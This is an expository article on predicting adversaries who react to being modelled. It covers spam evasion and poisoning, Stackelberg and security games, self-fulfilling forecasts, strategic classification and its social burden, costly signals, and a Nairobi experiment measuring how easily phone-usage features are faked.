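# Predicting an adversary who knows it is being modeled

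## Background: when the subject reacts to the prediction

A predictor is any rule, statistical model or analyst that turns observed signs into a guess about something unobserved. Banks use predictors to guess who will repay a loan, email services to guess which messages are spam, and military staffs to guess where an enemy will land. In each case, the people being predicted may know of the predictor and may gain from some of its errors. A party in that position is an adversary, whether or not it is hostile. Examples include a loan applicant who pads an application and a general who fields a fake army. How well anyone can predict an adversary depends heavily on what the adversary can change and when.

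### Learning from past cases

Engineers build most modern predictors from examples. For a spam filter, they collect old messages, called the training data, and describe each one by its features, the observed attributes that the filter will use as input, such as the sender's address or the words in the subject line. Each message also has a label, spam or not spam, which the filter should predict. A training algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for the one with the smallest error on the examples. In the simplest version, the error is the share of messages for which the rule's prediction differs from the label. More generally, it is the average of a loss function, which assigns a number to each kind of mistake according to how serious it is. After training comes deployment, when the filter applies the chosen rule to messages that have no label.

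A spam filter's low error on old messages is useful only under the assumption that past and future messages are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. Under that assumption, a filter that misclassifies 2 percent of a large sample it was not trained on will misclassify about 2 percent of messages in use. The filter does not need to capture why spam looks the way it does, because a correlation is enough if it lasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the standard theory of machine learning assumes a source of data that no model's predictions can affect.

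### Three points of attack

An adversary can break this assumption by changing the case it presents to a trained model, the data that will train the next model, or its own behavior once it knows a prediction.

Presenting a doctored case, which security researchers call evasion, is the most familiar of these. The adversary leaves the model alone and manipulates a feature, which means changing it to change the prediction without changing the underlying fact. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. He added an invisible first part containing the names of reputable web domains, which was meant for the filter, but the messages were still spam. Evasion usually has a manipulation cost, which is whatever the adversary gives up to change a feature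 by a given amount.

Spammers also attack the training data. Gmail users can report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, and between late November 2017 and early 2018 Bursztein's team saw at least four large campaigns in which spammers reported masses of spam as legitimate mail. Evasion gets a message past the current filter, whereas false reports, if they work, change the boundary the next filter learns and therefore how it treats messages that nobody has disguised. This is usually called poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also describes a hybrid, the backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the case it wants the model to get wrong.

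An adversary who acts on a known prediction changes the outcome being predicted. Suppose guards predict which airport terminal an attacker will choose and post themselves there. An attacker who learns of the plan will go to another terminal. The guards may have interpreted all the evidence correctly, and checking it for tampering would not have helped, because no one had tampered with it.

In practice, one act by an adversary can affect both the current prediction and the training of later models. Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that users label only the filter's mistakes, and that many users never label anything. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless training procedure could treat most copies as good mail, and the disguise that fooled the current filter would then help train the next one.

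### What the adversary wants

Most research on loans, hiring and admissions assumes a self-interested agent who wants a favorable decision and doesn't otherwise care whether the predictor is right. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of this work, defines the agent's utility as the value of the decision minus the cost of changing the features. Such an agent stops manipulating when the cost exceeds the benefit, and an applicant who deserves the loan wants the decision an accurate bank would make. Some of the changes agents make are real improvements rather than manipulation. A student who studies harder to pass an admission threshold becomes a better candidate, whereas one who switches schools to get a higher class rank may change only the rank.

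An outright opponent gains exactly what the predictor loses, which makes the contest zero-sum. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err, usually assumes this kind of opponent. Training prepares the model for the most damaging alteration within a size limit, whatever wrong answer that alteration produces.

Training a model against worst-case attacks lowers its accuracy when the worst case does not occur. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured this loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model with ordinary training classified 93.1 percent of unaltered images correctly. A model trained against worst-case alterations classified 79.8 percent of the same images correctly, and 45.5 percent when a worst-case opponent altered them. The paper also tested opponents with narrower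 aims. Against opponents who gained from only one particular wrong answer for each class, the defended model averaged 69.9 percent, and against those with three useful wrong answers per class, it averaged 58.5 percent. A learner who knows the opponent's aims can therefore defend against less and keep more of its ordinary accuracy, but a learner who is mistaken about those aims is left undefended against the real ones.

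Both kinds of adversary differ from an ordinary shift in the data. A model of electricity demand trained on summer months will fail in winter, but winter comes whichever model the utility uses, and a year of fresh data largely fixes the problem. Spam also changes over time, and Taylor and colleagues report that its source and content can change by the hour in a dedicated campaign. But the spammers make these changes in response to the filter. Taylor and colleagues compare the campaign to a game of moves and counter-moves, in which a different filter would have drawn different spam.

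### Best responses, commitment and chance

In game theory, a party's best response is the action that gives it the best outcome, given what the other party does. In a Stackelberg game, one party, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. For example, when a bank publishes its lending rule, the bank is the leader and the applicants are the followers.

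John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, took a small example from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him, follows in a special train. Each can get off at Dover or at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and if they choose the same station, Holmes dies. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave to Moriarty. The game is zero-sum, so Holmes wants these payoffs to be as low as possible.

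| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty is the predictor because he must guess where Holmes will get off. Suppose Moriarty commits first and Holmes finds out. If Moriarty commits to Dover, Holmes's best response is Canterbury and Moriarty gets 0. If he commits to Canterbury, Holmes rides on to Dover and Moriarty gets −50. Moriarty does better with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose he goes to Dover with probability p. His expected payoff is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50, if Holmes goes to Dover, and 100(1 − p) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. Holmes will choose the stop that gives Moriarty the smaller payoff, so Moriarty does best by making the two equal, at p = 0.6. He then expects 40 whatever Holmes does, and Holmes gains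 nothing from knowing the probabilities.

This is Moriarty's maximin strategy, the one whose lowest possible expected payoff is highest. He could work it out from his own payoffs, without knowing what Holmes wants. By the same kind of calculation, Holmes should go to Dover with probability 0.4, which limits Moriarty's expected payoff to 40. The two calculations give the same number because of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many options. If both men play this way, Moriarty catches Holmes 48 percent of the time. With a perfect model of Holmes, Moriarty would know that Holmes had a 40 percent chance of going to Dover, but he still couldn't predict which station Holmes would choose on the day. If Holmes drifted to 50 percent and Moriarty noticed, Moriarty could go to Dover every time and raise his expected payoff to 50.

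In a zero-sum game, a leader who commits to the right mixed strategy neither gains nor loses by it. Where interests only partly conflict, she can gain by committing. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Up is worth one point more to the leader than Down, whatever the follower does, so when both choose at once she plays Up. The follower's best response is Left, which gives her 1. If she commits to Down, his best response becomes Right, and she gets 2. If she commits to playing Down just over half the time, he still prefers Right, and her expected payoff is close to 2.5. A promise to play Down would not work without a binding commitment, because he knows that she would break it.

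Airport and coast guard patrols have used this model. The guards commit to a random schedule, and an attacker may watch for weeks before choosing a target. The guards often don't know whether the attacker is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that, under a natural restriction on the game, the guards' best schedule to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move without observing each other. Uncertainty about surveillance therefore need not change the plan. This result does not always hold when one attacker can strike several targets.

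### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Morgenstern had used the chase to Dover in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, years before he worked with von Neumann, to illustrate a problem he thought hopeless. Holmes should expect Moriarty at Dover and get off the train early, Moriarty should expect that, Holmes should expect Moriarty to expect it, and the reasoning never stops. Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts have the same problem. Firms and investors act on an authoritative forecast and change the outcome, and if the forecaster corrects for their reaction, they react to the correction. He concluded that economic theory and statistics could not make such forecasts possible.

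A reply came in 1954, from the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and separately from Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls. They accepted that a public forecast changes what happens, and looked for a forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the response function R give the outcome that each forecast produces:

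y = R(ŷ)

A forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At least one such forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ = 0 and at most zero when ŷ = 1. Because the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of many quantities at once.

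Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share of drivers who will take a bridge instead of a tunnel, and drivers avoid whichever they expect to be crowded. If the forecast is ŷ, the share who take the bridge is R(ŷ) = 1.2 − 2ŷ, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. A forecast of 0.5 leads only 0.2 of the drivers to take the bridge. If the service then announces 0.2, 0.8 take it. Announcing 0.8 empties the bridge, announcing 0 fills it, and further corrections alternate between 0 and 1 forever, which is the regress Morgenstern described. Yet a forecast of 0.4 comes true, since 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) insisted that a correct forecast can exist even when repeated corrections don't reach it, in reply to a philosopher who took their theorem to be about corrections that gradually converge.

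The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but finding it is harder. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know R, including how far people believe the forecast. In the bridge example, suppose half the drivers ignore the service and 70 percent of those take the bridge out of habit. The correct forecast is now 0.475, and if the service still announced 0.4, the actual share taking the bridge would be 0.55. In richer settings, a correct forecast may not exist at all. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets under uncertainty there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

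Continuity is also a more plausible assumption for a crowd than for an adversary. The drivers want a clear road, and none of them gains from the service's mistakes. A single opponent who controls the outcome can wait for the forecast and do the reverse, which makes R jump exactly where the forecaster needs it to be continuous. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that even then, a learner who may randomize its forecasts can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average. He also showed that forecasts can pass strict tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

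Economists ran into the same problem with policy. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, holds that relationships observed under one economic policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later. In 2020, Perdomo and several colleagues put the feedback into the field's basic equations by letting the distribution of the data depend on the model in use.

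## Changing what a finished classifier sees

The equations of Perdomo and his colleagues allow the data to depend on the model, but they do not explain why the data change. A designer who knows what each applicant can change, and how much money or effort each change takes, can work out in advance what data her model will receive. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), gave this problem its standard form. It starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well in school. The number of books would therefore be useful to a classifier, meaning a predictor that sorts cases into classes such as admit and reject. But parents who learn that books count can buy many and never open them.

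### The published rule and the best response

Strategic classification is a Stackelberg game in which the designer leads. She publishes a classifier f, and each agent studies it before deciding which features to show. Write x for the agent's true features and x′ for the features it shows. Let f(x′) be 1 if the classifier accepts and 0 if it rejects, and let c(x, x′) be the manipulation cost of going from x to x′. If acceptance is worth 1, the agent's best response is

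Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ f(x′) − c(x, x′) ]

where "argmax" means the choice of x′ that makes the bracket largest. In practice, an agent that f already accepts changes nothing. An agent that f would reject looks for the cheapest x′ that f accepts, and moves there if the cost is less than 1. (Hardt and colleagues score the two decisions as +1 and −1, so their agents will pay up to 2.)

The designer wants correct decisions after everyone has moved. Let h(x) be the correct decision for an agent with true features x, and let the agents come from a distribution D. She chooses f to maximize

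P[ f(Δ(x)) = h(x) ], with x drawn from D.

Ordinary training compares all candidate classifiers on the same data. Here Δ changes with f, so the designer has to judge each candidate on the data that would arise in response to it.

Earlier work on adversarial classification used zero-sum games. Hardt and colleagues thought these games were a poor fit for problems like admissions, because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits her.

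### A cutoff of 70 for a standard of 60

Suppose 1,000 applicants have true test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a college wants everyone whose true score is at least 60. Admission is worth 1 and each point costs 0.1 to fake, so nobody will fake more than 10 points. (At exactly 10 points the cost equals the gain, and we can assume that the applicant goes ahead.)

If the college publishes a cutoff of 60, the 100 applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 fake a 60 and are wrongly admitted. If it publishes 70, an applicant with a true score of 60 can just reach the cutoff, while one with 59 would have to pay 1.1 and so doesn't fake. The college then admits exactly the people it wanted, but the qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 have to fake to get in.

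| Published cutoff | Unqualified applicants admitted | Qualified applicants who must fake | Average cost per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 50 | 50 | 0.031 |
| 70 | 0 | 100 | 0.125 |

At each of these cutoffs, the applicants together spend 50 on faking. A higher cutoff shifts this spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones. With a cutoff of 70, about 100 applicants also show a score of exactly 70 and nobody shows a score in the sixties, so the college can no longer tell a true 61 from a true 69, though it doesn't need to for this one decision.

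The calculation assumes that everyone fakes whenever it benefits them. Podimata notes that most of the research makes this assumption, although real agents seldom have full information about the rule. Suppose that only half of the applicants at each score are willing and able to fake. The college then rejects 50 qualified applicants who stay honest if the cutoff is 70, and admits 50 unqualified applicants who fake if it is 60. Every cutoff in between also produces 50 mistakes. If fewer than half of the applicants fake, the college makes the fewest mistakes by publishing a cutoff of 60, the same one it would use if nobody faked.

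### What honest applicants pay

The last column of the table is an instance of what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call social burden. For each person who deserves acceptance, they take the lowest cost at which that person could get accepted, and then average:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ]

where y = 1 marks the deserving. They proved that the burden is unavoidable for a broad class of costs, which they call outcome monotonic. Under such a cost, an agent pays more the further it raises its apparent chance of a good outcome, and pays nothing to lower it.

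In the proof, any classifier has the same effect as some cutoff on the probability of a good outcome, because agents always choose the easiest way to be accepted. As the designer raises this cutoff from the level that would be best without manipulation, accuracy rises to its maximum, and the burden rises with it. Any classifier that is more accurate under manipulation than the naive one is therefore also more burdensome, and the most accurate one imposes the largest burden in this range.

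Milli and colleagues conclude that many institutions should settle for something in between. Their example is an organization handing out aid after a natural disaster. The people who need help most can hardly adjust their features, but false claims use up supplies. In the table above, a cutoff of 65 removes half of the mistakes while imposing a quarter of the burden.

The trade-off between accuracy and social burden is sometimes small. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) added a penalty for social burden when training a classifier to predict credit card default. A mild penalty reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. Classifiers that are about equally accurate can differ in how much they demand of honest people, so a designer can choose one that demands less.

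A single rule also weighs differently on people whose costs differ. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied two groups, one of which pays more for the same change. The designer must publish one rule for both. If the true standard is τ, the cutoff that would sort a group perfectly is

σ = c⁻¹( c(τ) + 1 )

where c(τ) is what it costs that group to have a score of τ. This is the highest score that someone exactly at the standard would pay to reach. In the college example, σ is 70 for applicants who pay 0.1 per point. For a second group that pays 0.2 per point, perhaps because its members cannot afford test preparation, σ is 65. If the college publishes 70, it rejects members of the second group with true scores between 60 and 65. If it publishes 65, it admits members of the first group with true scores between 55 and 60. Any cutoff between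 65 and 70 produces some of both errors, and any cutoff outside that range does worse. The college's mistakes always favor the group that can manipulate cheaply.

Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the second group, an obvious remedy, leaves both groups worse off and helps only the designer. In the college example, suppose the college minds rejecting a qualified applicant more than admitting an unqualified one, so it publishes a cutoff of 65. It then pays half of the second group's costs. Both groups now pay 0.1 per point, and the college can raise the cutoff to 70 and make no mistakes. A member of the second group with a true score of 64 used to pay 0.2 for one point and now pays 0.6 for six. Those at 60 still pay 1 and those above 70 still pay nothing, so nobody in that group gains. The first group loses too, because its members must reach a higher cutoff and some of them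 no longer get in.

Some evidence suggests that real populations differ in the way that makes burdens unequal. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, a lender that raises its cutoff to guard against manipulation widens the gap between the burdens on the two groups of reliable borrowers. The scores and repayments are real data, but the study assumes how hard it is to gain a point.

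Few people will mind if a spam filter burdens spammers, but the objection still applies to honest senders whose messages look like spam and who must rewrite them to get through.

### Gaming and real improvement

So far every added point has been fake, because in the model h depends only on the features the agent had at the start. But some applicants respond to a cutoff by studying, and a rule designed as if their improvement were fake will hold them to too high a standard.

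In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguished gaming from improvement with a causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and random noise. When an agent changes a variable, the change affects the variables it causes, but not those that cause it. Suppose a software company favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. The company gets better engineers if contributing builds skill. But if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make the applicants better engineers. The company's old records may show the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

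To measure the effect of a classifier, Miller and colleagues compare the average true quality Y after agents respond with the average before:

I(f) = E[ Y after the response to f ] − E[ Y ]

The paper defines f as incentivizing improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. To tell which one a classifier incentivizes, its designer has to know what changes cost agents as well as which features are causes of quality and which are only symptoms. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier uses only a symptom, but agents improve anyway because changing a cause and the symptom together costs less than changing the symptom alone.

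Their main theorem is that finding a classifier that incentivizes improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Suppose a method could always find an improving classifier if one existed, and someone applied it to a problem in which agents can change only one feature, and can change it easily. The method would find an improving classifier exactly when that feature affects quality. Repeating this for other features and outcomes would reveal the causal structure. Past correlations alone are generally not enough to determine that structure, so the method would need some other source of causal knowledge.

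Mistakes of this kind are common. Miller and colleagues cite evidence, for example, that rewarding employees for punctuality did not raise productivity. They also showed that a designer needs causal knowledge to construct outcome-monotonic costs. The proof about social burden assumes that costs have this form, but a lender could not establish that from its records alone.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two ways researchers have tried to obtain the missing knowledge from agents' reactions. A designer can change the rule over several rounds and observe what follows, which amounts to an indirect experiment. Or she can use the rules she has already published as instruments, meaning variables that affect the outcome only by changing what people do. The work it describes on both methods deals with regression, where the model predicts a number, rather than yes-or-no decisions.

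### When the best rule is easy to find

Suppose the designer has decided that the agents' changes are all gaming, and that accuracy is her only concern. She still has to find the best classifier, and how hard this is depends on the form of the manipulation cost. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs they call separable. In the simplest kind, every combination of features x has a price g(x), and an agent pays the difference:

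c(x, x′) = max{ 0, g(x′) − g(x) }

A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books, the difference between the two prices. In the general form, the prices before and after the change can come from different functions. Under such a cost, everyone's least costly way to be accepted is to move to the accepted combination with the lowest price, t. Getting in is worth the cost to an agent if g(x) is at least t − 1, whatever else the classifier accepts. Two classifiers with the same t admit the same people, so the designer loses nothing by publishing the rule "accept if g(x′) ≥ t" and looking for the best t. She computes g for each past example, counts the errors each possible cutoff would cause after manipulation, and keeps the cutoff with the fewest. In the college example, g is 0.1 times the score and the best t is 7.

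With enough examples, this method comes as close as the designer likes to the highest accuracy any classifier can achieve under manipulation. This holds even for some problems where an accurate classifier would be very hard to compute if nobody manipulated, because the agents' movements blur the fine distinctions that make those problems hard. The same blurring may also make the highest achievable accuracy low. For example, if the number of books is the best sign of a good student but books are free, the designer cannot use that number, and even her optimal rule may be poor.

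Under other cost functions, the accepted combination of features that is easiest to reach varies from agent to agent. Accepting one more combination may let in both people the designer wants and people she doesn't, and the harm depends on whether another accepted combination already lets the unwanted ones in. So she must choose all the accepted combinations together. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best choice is NP-hard, which means no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even if the designer knows the correct decision for every member of the population and the cost behaves like a distance, equal in both directions and never reduced by a detour.

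The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an admissions problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions, and the task is to satisfy every clause without contradiction. The admissions problem has a deserving applicant for each pair of clauses. To admit that applicant, the designer must accept a profile that stands for two compatible conditions, one from each clause. Accepting that profile also admits two undeserving applicants, one for each condition. The proof weights the applicants so that the designer comes out ahead only if she admits every deserving applicant and just one undeserving applicant per clause. She can do this exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to find the best classifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

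The theorem also covers approximate answers, but only those whose permitted error shrinks as the population grows. A designer who accepts a rougher answer may still find one quickly. Any cost on a finite population is the minimum of some number k of separable costs, and Hardt and colleagues extended their method to costs of this form, with a running time that grows exponentially in k. The extended method is practical if agents have a few distinct ways to manipulate, but not if almost every agent has its own.

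### Simulated spammers

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 features and assigned each a cost by judgment, describing the exact values as rather arbitrary. Adding words or capital letters had a cost of 0.1 per standard deviation of the feature. Gaining followers had a cost of 1. Removing web addresses also had a cost of 1, because a spam message earns less without its link.

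They compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that adds up weighted features and applies a cutoff. To make the test fairer, they gave the simulated spammers a different cost function from the one their algorithm assumed. Their algorithm was still more accurate, even with a small amount of manipulation.

Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated this experiment with a method that doesn't need separable costs. During training, it calculates where each example would move in response to the current classifier, measures the error on the moved examples, and adjusts the classifier to reduce it. Adjusting in small steps requires the error to change smoothly, but an agent's best response jumps once moving becomes worthwhile. They therefore replaced the sharp step between rejection and acceptance with a smooth curve when calculating the moves. Podimata considers this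 a limitation, because in many situations that motivate the research, the designer's loss has no smooth form once agents respond.

An ordinary classifier was right 81 percent of the time on unaltered tips. When simulated spammers altered their tips in response to it, its accuracy fell to about 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A classifier trained to anticipate these changes reached about 80 percent, as long as squared distance made up at least a fifth of the cost of altering a tip and a linear cost made up the rest. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues did worse than in the original experiments. It reached about 69 percent when the cost was almost purely linear, the kind of cost it was designed for, and dropped to 50 percent as the share of squared distance grew.

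In both studies, a program rather than a real spammer computed every move from an assumed cost function. The classifier that recovered to 80 percent had trained with the same function that later determined the moves. Its recovery is good evidence that training can solve the problem once the designer has described it correctly, but weak evidence about how far actual spammers would go.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested the effect of a wrong description, using artificial data that a classifier could separate almost perfectly without manipulation. A designer who overestimated the manipulation cost by a factor of four got 74 percent accuracy, while one who prepared for the worst cost in a wide range around the same estimate got 91 percent. In another test, two features were tied together, so agents could not change one without the other. A designer who anticipated manipulation but overlooked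 the tie got only 52 percent, much worse than the 89 percent for one who ignored manipulation altogether.

### Best responses to nonlinear models

Most of this research uses linear classifiers because agents' best responses to them are easy to compute. If the penalty for moving is squared distance, an agent goes straight to the boundary, or stays where it is if the boundary is too far. A neural network's boundary can bend and fold, and no general formula gives the way across it with the smallest penalty. A designer who wants to train a network against manipulation must first search for the moves that agents would make.

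An older search method moves each simulated agent step by step to increase the network's numerical score minus the cost of moving, although agents care only about the final decision. As a result, some agents move further than they need to, and others stay put when they could have been accepted. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) restates the agent's problem as finding the lowest-cost move that the classifier accepts and that costs less than acceptance is worth. Its method attaches an adjustable penalty to each of these two requirements and alternates between improving the move and raising the penalty on any requirement the move violates. If the resulting move still violates a requirement, the agent stays where it was. The method is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost move only under mathematical conditions that most networks do not meet.

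They applied it to a public dataset of borrowers to predict financial distress. A small neural network with ordinary training was 73.6 percent accurate on unaltered data but 50.0 percent accurate once simulated borrowers responded, no better than a coin toss. Training against the responses raised accuracy on the responding borrowers only to 54.3 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered data to 62.5 percent. Levanon and Rosenfeld, by contrast, reported nearly full recovery for linear classifiers.

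A slight change to a classifier changes both its decisions and the moves that agents will make in response. The older training procedure accounted only for the first effect. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, the same researchers (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) derived a formula for the second and included both. On nine datasets with simulated responses, the new procedure had the highest accuracy on six, where it beat ordinary training by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and tied with ordinary training on a seventh. It lost on the other two, reaching 64.5 percent on one of them, against 86.0 percent for a simpler version that left out the second effect.

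The 2026 experiments also show how much a robustness test depends on the skill of the simulated agents. For a network trained on records of bank customers, the older search found that 0.4 percent of cases could change the decision at an acceptable cost, while the new search found 12.8 percent. A bank relying on the older search would have thought its network almost immune. Both searches count only moves that succeed and are worth their cost, so the true share is at least 12.8 percent, and real customers may find moves that both searches miss.

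## Signals that are costly to fake, and whether secrecy helps

In the simulations by Levanon and Rosenfeld and by Geary and colleagues, a programmer decided how hard each change would be. A designer dealing with real people has to find this out, because it determines which features still carry information once people respond to the rule.

### When a signal separates honest people from imitators

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described a job market in which employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1. Schooling teaches nothing, but each year of it costs a productive worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. An employer offers a wage of 2 to applicants with at least s years of schooling and 1 to the rest, so completing s years raises an applicant's wage by 1.

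A productive worker will get s years of schooling if the cost, 0.5s, is less than the gain of 1. An unproductive worker, whose cost is s, will go without it if s is more than 1. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the two groups. If a year cost both groups the same, every requirement would attract both or neither, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma, however expensive it was. To separate the groups, the signal must cost an imitator more than an honest sender, and the gain must lie between the two costs.

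The college in the previous section met this condition even though every applicant paid the same 0.1 per faked point. Qualified applicants started closer to the cutoff of 70, so reaching it cost them less.

### Muddled information

In Spence's model, the employer can rely on productive workers being the ones who find the signal easier to produce. In practice, some people are better at gaming a rule for reasons unrelated to the trait being predicted, so a high value of the feature may come from a deserving person or a skilled manipulator. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik named this problem in a 2019 paper, *Muddled Information*, and showed that observers learn less from people's behavior when they don't know how easily each person can manipulate it.

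A small example shows how much weight the feature should then get. Suppose the predictor wants to know y, which equals a feature x when nobody manipulates, and that x has mean 0 and variance 1. Each person receives a payment of α + βx′, where x′ is the value the person shows. Raising the feature by d brings in βd and costs ½cd², where c measures how hard the feature is to fake. The best choice is

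d = β/c

If c is the same for everyone, everyone raises the feature by the same amount. The predictor can subtract this increase through α, so its predictions are as good as before, although everyone has wasted some effort.

Now suppose half the people cannot manipulate at all and the other half have c = ½, and that x is unrelated to which half a person is in. The second group raises the feature by 2β, which adds 2β² to its payments. The predictor can subtract only the average, β², so each person's payment is off by β² in one direction or the other. The average squared error is

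L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from giving an informative feature too little weight, and the second is the loss from gaming. A weight of β = 1 would be right if nobody manipulated the feature, but with gaming it gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the feature. The best weight is about 0.59, which gives an error of 0.29.

A predictor that only fitted the best line to the manipulated data would settle on a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32. It would account for the noise that gaming has already added, but not for how a lower weight gives people less reason to game. Frankel and Kartik argued in a later paper that a designer who can commit to a rule should give manipulable data less weight than the best fit to that data would.

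With two features, a designer can also shift weight from one to the other. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran a simulation in which the better predictor was also eight times easier to fake. Using their proportions, let y = 1.4x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent with variance 1. As before, half the people cannot manipulate, and for the others c is ½ for the first feature and 4 for the second. The error becomes

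L = (1.4 − β₁)² + (1 − β₂)² + (β₁² + β₂²/8)²

| Rule | Weight on cheap feature | Weight on costly feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore manipulation | 1.40 | 1.00 | 4.35 |
| Use neither feature | 0 | 0 | 2.96 |
| Drop the cheap feature | 0 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| Minimize error after manipulation | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on the easily faked feature by about half and the weight on the hard-to-fake feature by an eighth. It also does much better than a rule that leaves out the easily faked feature, which many designers would instinctively exclude.

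Standard ways of shrinking a model's weights don't achieve the same thing. LASSO, a common method that penalizes large weights and drops features that add little, would remove the costly feature first here, because it predicts less well in unmanipulated data. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, showed that penalized regressions trained on clean data become biased when later subjects manipulate. (The second author is the Goodhart of Goodhart's law.)

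The advice to reduce a feature's weight has an exception. If the people the predictor is looking for can fake the feature more easily than others can, as in Spence's job market, manipulation becomes evidence in their favor, and the feature may deserve more weight than it had in data without manipulation.

### Measuring the cost of faking in Kenya

A designer needs values for c to use any of this. Björkegren and colleagues measured them in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, which ran until January 2020. They chose a setting where gaming was already a problem. Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analyzing how applicants use their phones, and an estimated 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time.

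Participants installed an app that recorded when they called and texted, which apps they used, where they went and how they charged their phones, but not message content. The researchers derived more than 1,000 features from these records. An intake survey collected the facts to be predicted, such as income and marital status, and a short test measured intelligence. Financial regulations kept the team from making real loans, so it paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

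Each week, the app randomly assigned each participant a challenge. In control weeks, people received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behavior, so the team could observe what they normally did. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behavior, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The team varied both the behavior and the rate, and sometimes deducted money instead. People should change a behavior by β/c, where β is the rate and c is the cost of changing the behavior, so dividing the rate by the average change gives the cost. The responses were roughly proportional to the rates, as the formula implies, though people reacted less to deductions.

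The team estimated costs for more than 60 behaviors this way. The table's last column gives the response these estimates imply for a typical participant.

| Behavior | Estimated cost c | Extra actions per week at 1 US cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

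Behavior that depended on other people was generally harder to fake, although the difference almost disappeared for texts, perhaps because sending a text often brings a reply. Participants also found it easier to inflate a total than to change a pattern. They barely changed the average length of their calls, how much their texting varied from day to day, or the share of time they spent near the research center. Some good predictors, such as the phone's average battery level, were easy to fake.

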